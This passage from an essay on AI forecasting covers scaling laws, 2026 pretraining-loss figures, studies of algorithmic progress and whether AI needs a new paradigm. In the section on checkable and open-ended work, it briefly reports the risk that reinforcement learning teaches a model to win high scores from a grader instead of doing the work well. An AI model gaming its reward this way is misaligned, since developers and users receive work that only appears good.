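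Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes the many techniques of modern AI as ways of "harnessing the intelligence coming from a much simpler and less interpretable process". That process is training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor can store a text in fewer bits. A word it gave a probability of 1 in 2 takes one bit, and a word it gave 1 in 1,024 takes ten. To compress well, a model has to capture whatever produced the text. Sutskever used to argue this himself. In 2023 he gave the example of a detective novel that names the culprit on its last page, where predicting the name requires understanding the plot.

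Amodei and Pachocki have a commercial interest in this view, though they also see results that outsiders do not. Amodei does not deny the gaps that critics point to, but he doubts that all of them need closing. For example, a model that can read a million words of background before it starts a job may need much less of the continual learning that Patel says models lack.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, holds a middle view. In December 2025 he said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of an AGI system and might be all of it. He also suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed, and he has named continual learning and long-term planning among the gaps. In early 2026 he still gave about even odds of AGI by the end of the decade, which would require those breakthroughs to come soon. He therefore accepts part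 of the sceptics' second premise, but not that the search will be slow.

### The Bitter Lesson

Amodei has compared his hypothesis to Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation had worked best by a large margin. Researchers typically build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a rival method overtakes the program by searching or learning on a larger scale. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching huge numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how strong players think. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges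 and shapes.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. During a typical project of a few years, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve performance. Over a slightly longer period, the amount available grows enormously, and methods that cannot use the extra computation fall behind.

The lesson counts against adding structure by hand, such as the symbolic component that Marcus wants. It gives less support to LLMs than their defenders often assume. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that LLMs use vast computation but also depend on human text. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. Someone also had to discover each winning method in his essay. A vision program from the 1980s running on a million times more computation would still have used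 hand-designed edge detection. Sutton's history suggests what kind of method will win, but the field might not have found that method yet.

### Limits that models passed

Defenders of current methods also point to failed predictions. In a January 2022 podcast interview, LeCun gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but he believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. Fourteen months later, GPT-4 answered such questions correctly. Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4.

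The 2021 paper that introduced MATH, a collection of competition problems, reported that the best model tested solved 6.9% of them. The paper extended the trend and concluded that making models bigger would be an impractical way to reach strong mathematical reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, then paid professional forecasters to predict future scores. They expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% only in 2025. Google's Minerva, a large language model trained further on mathematical text, reached 50.3% in June 2022. It wrote out its steps, and Google picked the most common of its many answers. The paper may have been right about size alone, but it and the forecasters underestimated how quickly other researchers would improve the methods.

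This record should make people less confident in predictions that LLMs will never do a particular thing, but it is selective, because optimists have been wrong too. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. Some of the old complaints still apply in weaker form. Marcus objected in his essay that models make things up, and GPT-6 Astra still does so on 4.2% of OpenAI's internal test for this problem, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

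The failed predictions were mostly about well-defined, testable tasks. Transformative AI is a much less definite target, so a critic can be wrong about every such task and still be right that current methods will stall before reaching it.

### What a scaling law predicts

The more quantitative case for current methods starts from scaling laws. In 2020 a team that included Jared Kaplan and Amodei, who both later co-founded Anthropic, measured how well language models of many sizes predicted text they had not seen. The team's charts, which the programming podcast CoRecursive reprints, show the error falling as a power law in computation, data and parameters. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind proposed a form that many people still use:

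L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

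DeepMind's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They give a model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, takes about the same computation to train but has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93. The law therefore implied that developers were making their models too big for their data. DeepMind had already built the first model, Gopher. It then built the second, Chinchilla, which did better on almost every test.

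Diminishing returns follow from the same formula. The part of the loss above E is called the reducible loss. Suppose that it falls as computation to the power −0.05. To halve it, a developer has to multiply computation by a factor k such that

k^(−0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a millionfold increase in computation takes about eight and a half years. If better algorithms also reduce the computation needed by a factor of three each year, an equivalent gain takes about five years.

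The result depends heavily on the exponent. The 0.05 figure comes from the 2020 paper, which fitted the total loss and assumed no floor E. DeepMind's constants imply an exponent of about 0.15 when a developer splits computation sensibly between parameters and data. At that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes only about 90 times more computation, or less than three years of growth at the same rate.

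Both sides can therefore cite the same curve. A sceptic points out that each improvement of the same size takes many times more resources than the last, and that chips, electricity and text are limited. A defender of scaling replies that the curve has held over many orders of magnitude with no sign of breaking down, and that small reductions in loss have brought large gains in ability. GPT-3 and GPT-4 could do many things their predecessors could not, although the loss had fallen only modestly.

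However, the formula covers only one recipe and one kind of data, and it leaves out reinforcement learning. It also does not connect loss to abilities, so nobody can use it to work out the loss at which a model could run a laboratory, or whether any loss is low enough. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's figures that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

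### Pretraining loss in 2026

Until November 2026, outsiders had to guess whether pretraining had reached a plateau, because companies kept their losses secret. On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Raschka (2026) explains the measure in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.4 as the next token after "I really like", its loss for that token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. A model's log-perplexity, the figure OpenAI published, is its average loss over all the tokens in a test text.

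OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, 2026). At these losses, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

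Most of this improvement came in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted the loss of 13 models against time and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left the newest internal model out of the fit. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

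A scaling law with steady growth in computation would not produce this shape. If computation grows by the same factor each year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. Something else must have changed, unless the measurements are misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions several doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison, and it admits that the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. He also objects that recent models train on more code, which would improve their predictions of code in particular.

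Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against the objection about code. He measured open-weight models' losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the choice of dataset made little difference to how loss related to capability, though he did not test OpenAI's models.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) recalls in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, ordinary human research and a stock of unused computation could have caused the jump, and the rate would fall again once OpenAI had used them up.

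Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's figures in reply on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) uses Anthropic's own measure, so only the changes can be compared with OpenAI's. In the values 机器之心 lists, the loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. By this rough calculation, Anthropic's pretraining progress also sped up, but only by a factor of two or three. The smaller speedup fits gw's view that part of OpenAI's sevenfold jump was a delayed correction.

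Both companies' data are strong evidence against the claim that pretraining has already stalled. They also show that Sutskever was describing a real trend when he declared the age of scaling over in November 2025. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. That trend ended about three months after Sutskever's declaration.

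Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate METR measured, OpenAI's internal models would reach that range between about February and April 2027, when people could check both his expectation and gw's explanation.

### Better recipes or more computation

A lower loss can come from a larger training run or a better recipe, and much of the improvement in 2026 seems to have come from better recipes. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, often far less. Epoch AI had estimated about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023. Even a run of 10^26 would be only five times larger, while three years of fivefold annual growth would have produced a much larger increase. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that most of the growth in ability had come from better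 algorithms, but that computation still matters a great deal because companies use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much better data and better model designs had each contributed to progress. They took published model recipes and public training datasets, one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The combined reduction was a factor of about 44 over six years, or nearly a factor of two each year.

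Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, far fewer than commercial training runs use. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well. They also think research on model design mattered mainly because it made huge training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Some improvements hardly help until the run is large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in one of 10^25. There is no single correct way to divide the credit for such gains between the algorithm and scale.

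These findings count more against the premise that a conceptual shift is needed than against the premise that pure scaling stalls. If Anthropic advanced the frontier with moderately sized runs, it did so by improving known methods, unless it is keeping a new idea secret. People may disagree about whether to call this scaling, as Sutskever foresaw, but for forecasts of AI progress it matters more whether AI systems can help make such improvements. Patel and Han report the view of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could find many improvements in data just by training models on different versions and comparing the results.

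If most of the gains come from collecting and filtering text, progress may still stall when there is no more good text to find. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can replace such text.

### Whether lower loss closes the gaps

The fall in loss is good evidence that models are getting better at predicting text, but it can be a poor guide to how capable they are. The table shows the losses of five OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests.

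| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Ability could therefore have kept improving even if pretraining had plateaued, and it need not speed up as much as pretraining recently has. According to 机器之心, METR found no matching jump in OpenAI's ECI scores.

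Ivanov tried to separate progress due to lower pretraining loss from progress due to other improvements. He used pretraining loss and release date to predict the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

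*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that, even within prediction, a lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. Suppose two models answer two-way questions by picking the option they rate more probable. The first gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time, so it gets every question right, with an average loss of 0.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the other. Its average loss is only 0.24, but it gets a tenth of the questions wrong.

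The gaps that LeCun, Chollet and Sutskever describe are even harder to detect from a loss curve. A model may reach a low loss after training on 200,000 times as much text as a child hears, but the loss would not show how inefficiently it had learned. The model's weights also stay fixed during the test, so a low loss does not demonstrate continual learning. A test on OpenAI's code contains little about how a cup moves when a robot's gripper touches it.

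Defenders of current methods have a good answer to Sutskever's complaint about generalization, which is that training a model to predict text also trains a form of quick learning. To predict the end of a long document well, a model has to learn from the beginning of it. In 2020, GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples without having been trained specifically to do so, and larger models were better at it. This answer works less well against Patel's complaint about learning on the job, because the model loses what it learned this way when the session ends.

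### Checkable and open-ended work

Some critics accept that current methods will keep improving but expect uneven progress. Verifiable rewards work for proofs and code, but no automatic check exists for a business strategy or a new research direction. On this view, the results in mathematics are weak evidence of what AI will do in the rest of the economy.

OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern fairly well. These are some of its results, with those of its predecessor:

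| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a compiled program does) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical answers) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Astra also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240. Its progress on design, medicine and biology was much smaller. But percentages on different tests do not measure equal amounts of ability, and the software result does not fit the pattern, since it barely changed even though a computer can run code. Astra's score on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, rose from 18.1% to 41.4%.

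Other evidence ties the gains to what developers choose to train. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around when companies introduced reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML V2, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on this sort of task. A computer can score the code, so automatic scoring was apparently not enough to speed up progress without relevant training.

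The speed-ups may also have been one-off gains. In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep in 2024, that Anthropic's did so in late 2025, and that neither trend had visibly doubled in slope again. The two companies may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times. If so, another speed-up would need a new method, though perhaps one no more radical than reinforcement learning was.

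Data from inside companies suggest that the gap is large in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need, with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the length of task AI could handle doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 20 months, which is short compared with a wait for a new paradigm. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, so the delay may be getting longer.

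The usual reply is that developers can make more kinds of work checkable. They can write detailed marking schemes, have another model grade the answers, or train the model on whether users accept its answers. Yann Dubois, a researcher at OpenAI, discusses this move from verifiable rewards to usefulness that is harder to measure in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. Skills may also carry over from work that is easy to check to work that isn't. For example, a model that has learned to notice its mistakes in proofs might also notice them in a legal argument.

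With this approach, a model may learn to get high scores from the grader instead of doing the work well. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that intensive training can amplify a reward flaw in even one of them. A model grader that gives conventional research proposals higher scores would train other models to write them.

Amodei expects skills to carry over from checkable to open-ended work, and told Patel he was almost certain there was a reliable path. But he still had a little doubt, even over the long term, about open-ended tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method.

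## Whether past AI advances came from new paradigms or small steps

Amodei and Sutskever both worked in AI research over the past decade but draw different lessons from it. Amodei sees a simple recipe that kept working as people gave it more computation, while Sutskever remembers a period before 2020 when the important advances came from trying new ideas. It is more plausible that the field now needs another conceptual shift if a few such shifts produced most of its progress. If the progress came from many small improvements instead, automated researchers could probably supply more of them.

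### Four advances and three criteria

Kuhn's account suggests three signs of a conceptual shift. Researchers take up problems they used to ignore or could not have stated, they change what they count as success, and skills that once made someone an expert lose much of their value.

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. The right label was missing from its top five labels 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The task and the scoring method were already established, and LeCun had built convolutional networks in the late 1980s. But vision researchers had spent years designing detectors for edges and textures by hand, and within a few years the field had little use for that skill.

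Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer in 2017. The leading translation systems were then recurrent networks, mostly long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. Other researchers had added attention to recurrent networks in 2014. The Google team kept the attention, removed the recurrence, and beat the best earlier systems on the standard translation tests. LSTM specialists had to learn a new architecture, but most of what they knew about training neural networks still applied.

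The turn to scaling around 2020 involved the least technical novelty of these advances but changed researchers' daily work the most. OpenAI built GPT-3 much like GPT-2 but made it over a hundred times larger. Teams had typically designed or adapted a separate model for each language task. Now they worked on how to divide computation between parameters and data and how to keep thousands of chips running together, and they judged a model by how many tasks it could do from a short instruction. Sutskever told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", until there were more companies than ideas. This resembles Kuhn's description of a field that acquires a paradigm and settles into normal science.

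Reasoning models arrived in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, but reinforcement learning was decades old, and people had been prompting models to write out their steps since 2022. Sutskever pointed to one new problem, which was that developers have to choose what to train on with reinforcement learning, unlike with pretraining. Skill at pretraining still mattered, because a model has to earn some reward before it can learn from it. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to better data, which had made models good enough to earn some reward from the start.

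| Advance | New problems | New standard of success | Old know-how lost value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | few at first | no | yes: hand-designed visual features |
| Transformer (2017) | few at first | no | partly: recurrent networks |
| Turn to scaling (2020) | yes | yes | yes: a separate design for each task |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning (2024) | yes | partly | little |

Almost every entry in the table is open to dispute. Someone who thinks a conceptual shift requires a new concept would not count the turn to scaling, which scores highest here. Someone who takes a longer view could count all four advances as part of one paradigm, deep learning, because each trains a layered network by adjusting its weights to reduce an error or raise a score. On that view, the field has had one revolution since 2012, based on ideas from the 1980s. The entries also depend on when the advances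 are judged. AlexNet opened up few new problems in 2012, but by 2016 much machine learning research was on problems that it had made worth attempting.

All four advances first succeeded on measures that people already used, such as the ImageNet score, translation tests, prediction error and mathematics problems. New standards came later, if at all. This is a bigger problem for the sceptics' argument, because AI researchers, unlike the chemists who tested oxygen, did not need a new standard to judge any of these advances.

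### What the studies of algorithmic progress measured

Another approach is to measure how much each change contributed. "Algorithmic progress in language models", by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates, one a guess by Amodei, that imply halving times of 6 and 7.5 months.

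The steadiness of the halving was partly an assumption, and fitting a smooth curve cannot show whether progress came from many small improvements or a few large steps. Ho later explained in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that he had modelled progress as exponential and dependent only on time, with every company's methods equally good at any given date. He also reports an objection by Parker Whitfill that this could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too fast.

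Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the steps by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Ho's estimate implied that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team ran ablations on a small transformer, changing one component at a time back to an older version and measuring how much worse the system became. They tested activation functions, position encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers.

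They measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match the old method at a given scale. Most of the changes had gains below 2. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, multiply to 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 because several of them solved overlapping problems. Even with generous allowances for better data and for other changes the team had not tested, the total at small scale stayed below 100, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

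The explanation they proposed is that some gains grow with the size of the training run. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with an old design and as C^(−b) with a new one, where b is larger than a. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

With hypothetical exponents of a = 0.07 and b = 0.1, f grows as C^0.3, so every thousandfold increase in computation makes the gain about eight times larger. The researchers observed something like this when they compared LSTMs with modern transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They found no similar widening of the gap between a modern transformer and one with 2017 design choices.

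Extrapolating to the size of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they arrived at a total gain of roughly 3,360. Because gains multiply, they divided the credit on a logarithmic scale:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |

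The two changes whose value depends on scale therefore account for 88% of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes more in bursts than smooth trends suggest, and that future progress may also depend on finding new architectures. Their analysis is the best quantitative support available for the second premise.

The estimate rests on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the training runs used at most 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for the LSTMs, and it describes as heroic the extrapolation over five further powers of ten. The version of the results that Epoch AI discusses extends to 10^23 operations and gives a total gain of a factor of over 20,000, so a modest change in the endpoint makes a big difference. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers abandoned them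 before anyone had worked out how best to scale them, while thousands of people spent years tuning transformers. Gundlach's team acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap.

### Follow-ups in 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tested whether the benefit of extra computation has changed since late 2022. The 2026 study related models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, to their training computation and let the slope differ between periods. The later slopes were all somewhat steeper than the first, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is consistent with Gundlach's results, which also showed no change in slope among transformers after 2017. If the large change happened once, around 2017, a study that begins in late 2022 should not find it.

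The choice of period matters just as much for the role of data. Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better model designs from 2019 to 2025. But they started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiments could not detect the switch to transformers that dominates Gundlach's table. Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total. Together, the two studies suggest that one change of architecture mattered a great deal in the 2010s, and that progress since then has come more from steady work such as filtering web pages and choosing a better mixture of text. Patel and Han also found that the gains from data and from models were largely independent. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in their test scores, so most of the improvements in data did not depend on a particular model design.

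Epoch AI finds both better data and gains that depend on scale plausible as explanations, but neither sufficient. It notes that AI kept improving in the year before its article without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily. Its best guess for total progress, including the stages after pretraining, is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be a millionfold, although the two designs are recognisably similar.

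*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithms favoured large training runs, but suggests a reason unrelated to paradigms, which is that researchers may have developed such algorithms because computation was growing so quickly. If it had grown slowly, they might have looked for methods that work well at a fixed size instead. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern of algorithms favouring large runs as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to the future.

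### What a few large gains can show about paradigms

A large gain in efficiency need not involve a conceptual shift. One example is the better balance between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan's team recommended that developers put most of their extra computation into larger models. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of the models tested, an incomplete count of their parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. DeepMind's corrected scaling law in 2022 improved efficiency more than any single component in Gundlach's ablations, but the correction amounted to measuring a constant more exactly, which is one of Kuhn's examples of "mopping up".

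Conversely, these studies can miss a conceptual shift. They measure how much computation a fixed result requires, so a decision to use a hundred times more computation doesn't count as progress. The turn to scaling, which fits Kuhn's criteria best, therefore has no row in Gundlach's table. The study also excludes reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, although Gundlach's team cites an estimate by Ho and a colleague that it was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation.

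Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress depends on which older design the new models are compared with. In a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers that all use the mixture-of-experts design, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% each year, but efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the annual rate of progress is zero. The comparison with LSTMs makes one old idea, used in ever larger models, look like a steady flow of discoveries. Trend lines are therefore a risky way to count past breakthroughs, for either side of the debate.

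Some small changes matter because larger ones depend on them. The 72% share credited to the transformer includes the value of later, minor improvements, such as better normalization, that kept large training runs stable.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the second premise, since a small number of changes probably accounted for much of the improvement in pretraining up to 2023. But one of those changes was a correction to a formula, and another was a new architecture built from known parts, which is a new paradigm only in the middle sense. None was a new account of what learning is, so a sceptic who thinks the next advance must be one is predicting something without precedent in the period these studies cover.

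### How much computation the breakthroughs needed

Sutskever argues that new ideas do not require the largest computers. He told Patel that AlexNet ran on two graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most networks train. The transformer took between 8 and 64 GPUs of 2017, and he estimated that 64 of those equal roughly two of today's. He added that the reasoning behind o1 did not need especially large amounts of computing power either. In the 1990s, by contrast, computing power was the bottleneck, and people with good ideas could only give demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He thinks the bottleneck is now ideas.

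Patel replied that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that people adopted it because it kept working as they tried it with more computation. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with fifty ideas would know which was the next transformer and which would fail at scale. Sutskever answered that his company has more computation for research than its funding suggests, because its rivals spend so much on serving customers and building products. Patel mentioned public estimates that OpenAI alone was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments.

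Gundlach's results support Patel here. In the smallest experiments, all the improvements since the LSTM, including the transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. A researcher who saw only those experiments would have rated the transformer as one useful change among several. By the same reasoning, some designs may do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones, and a laboratory that screens ideas with small tests would discard them.

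Other ideas do still work in larger models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible, because contestants fully document every record. The contest produced Muon, a procedure for adjusting a network's weights. Developers have since used it in models as large as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, so a small-scale experiment yielded a method useful in frontier models.

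This means that automated research needs separate resources for thinking of an idea and for establishing its value. AI systems might generate and test thousands of small variations with the compute needed for one large run, but researchers might still need the large run to learn which variation mattered.

### Anomalies and gradual change

Kuhn thought normal science was an especially effective way of bringing about a revolution. Scientists can notice an anomaly only if they know precisely what to expect, and they learn this through the detailed work of extending and testing a paradigm.

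The orbit of Mercury is a standard example. Its point of closest approach to the sun shifts slowly, and the pull of the other planets explains nearly all of the shift. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier showed that a small part remained unexplained, now estimated at 43 arcseconds a century, or just over a hundredth of a degree. Only generations of routine calculation with Newton's theory could have exposed such a small discrepancy.

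Scaling laws give AI research similarly precise expectations. A developer who can predict a model's loss to the third decimal place will notice deviations that someone who merely hopes for improvement would miss. If Kuhn is right, automated researchers who ran far more experiments and compared each result with a precise forecast would find anomalies faster. Conceptual shifts might then come sooner, even if AI systems only did normal science.

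How much sooner a new paradigm would arrive depends on what happens after an anomaly is discovered. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier's result, and he had developed his theory mainly in response to other problems. The weight that metals gain when roasted was also known long before anyone made good use of it. AI already has candidate anomalies, including Sutskever's example of models that excel at hard tests but then fail at simple corrections. If progress is limited by a shortage of people who can see what such a failure means, a longer list of anomalies would not help much. Machine learning does have one advantage over astronomy, since researchers can build a system to test a new explanation within days.

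Other philosophers doubted that science divides so neatly into normal work and revolutions. Stephen Toulmin argued in *Human Understanding* (1972) that concepts change much as species do. New variants appear all the time, and a discipline keeps the few that solve its problems better. He pointed out that many physicists lived through the change from Newton to Einstein and could explain at each stage why they had changed their minds. A change that looks like a revolution from a distance may look like a series of small, reasonable decisions to the people making it.

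Larry Laudan made a related objection in *Science and Values* (1984). Kuhn had treated theories, methods and aims as a package that scientists replace all at once. Laudan thought they usually change one at a time, and that scientists judge a change in one by what they still agree on about the others. The recent history of AI fits his description well. AlexNet used a different method but was judged by the same test as earlier systems. The turn to scaling changed researchers' aims while keeping the same kind of network, and reasoning models changed the source of feedback while keeping both the network and pretraining.

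If Toulmin and Laudan are right, the second premise presents a false choice, because a conceptual shift can consist of many small improvements. An AI system that can make each improvement, and score it by a measure that stays fixed throughout, might end up with ideas that look revolutionary compared with those it started from. A sceptic can answer that a series of sensible steps may lead only to a local optimum, as with the phlogiston theory, where every improvement seemed reasonable to the chemist who proposed it.

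### Whether anyone can test for a new paradigm

These disagreements will probably recur when a new system does something that sceptics thought impossible. Sceptics can call its newest component the missing paradigm, while defenders of current methods can call it a refinement, as has already happened with o3 and the symbolic notes of GPT-6 Astra. People also explain similar speed-ups differently. nostalgebraist observes that people credit Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 to help from coding agents, though nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's similar acceleration a year earlier, when such agents were much weaker.

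The philosopher Imre Lakatos had a useful standard for such cases. He considered a research programme healthy if it predicted new facts, and degenerating if it only adjusted itself to results that others had already found. By his standard, neither side should get credit for a label it applies afterwards. They would have to agree on at least four things before the result is known:

1. **The existing recipe.** As of December 2026, it could include layered networks that learn by gradual adjustment of their weights, pretraining by prediction, reinforcement learning from scores, written reasoning and notes, and weights that stay fixed during use. Better versions of anything on the list would count as refinements, whoever discovered them.
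2. **A comparison with more computation.** Researchers would remove the new component and give the old recipe, say, 100 times as much computation. If the old recipe caught up, the component had saved money. If it did not, the case for a conceptual shift would be much stronger.
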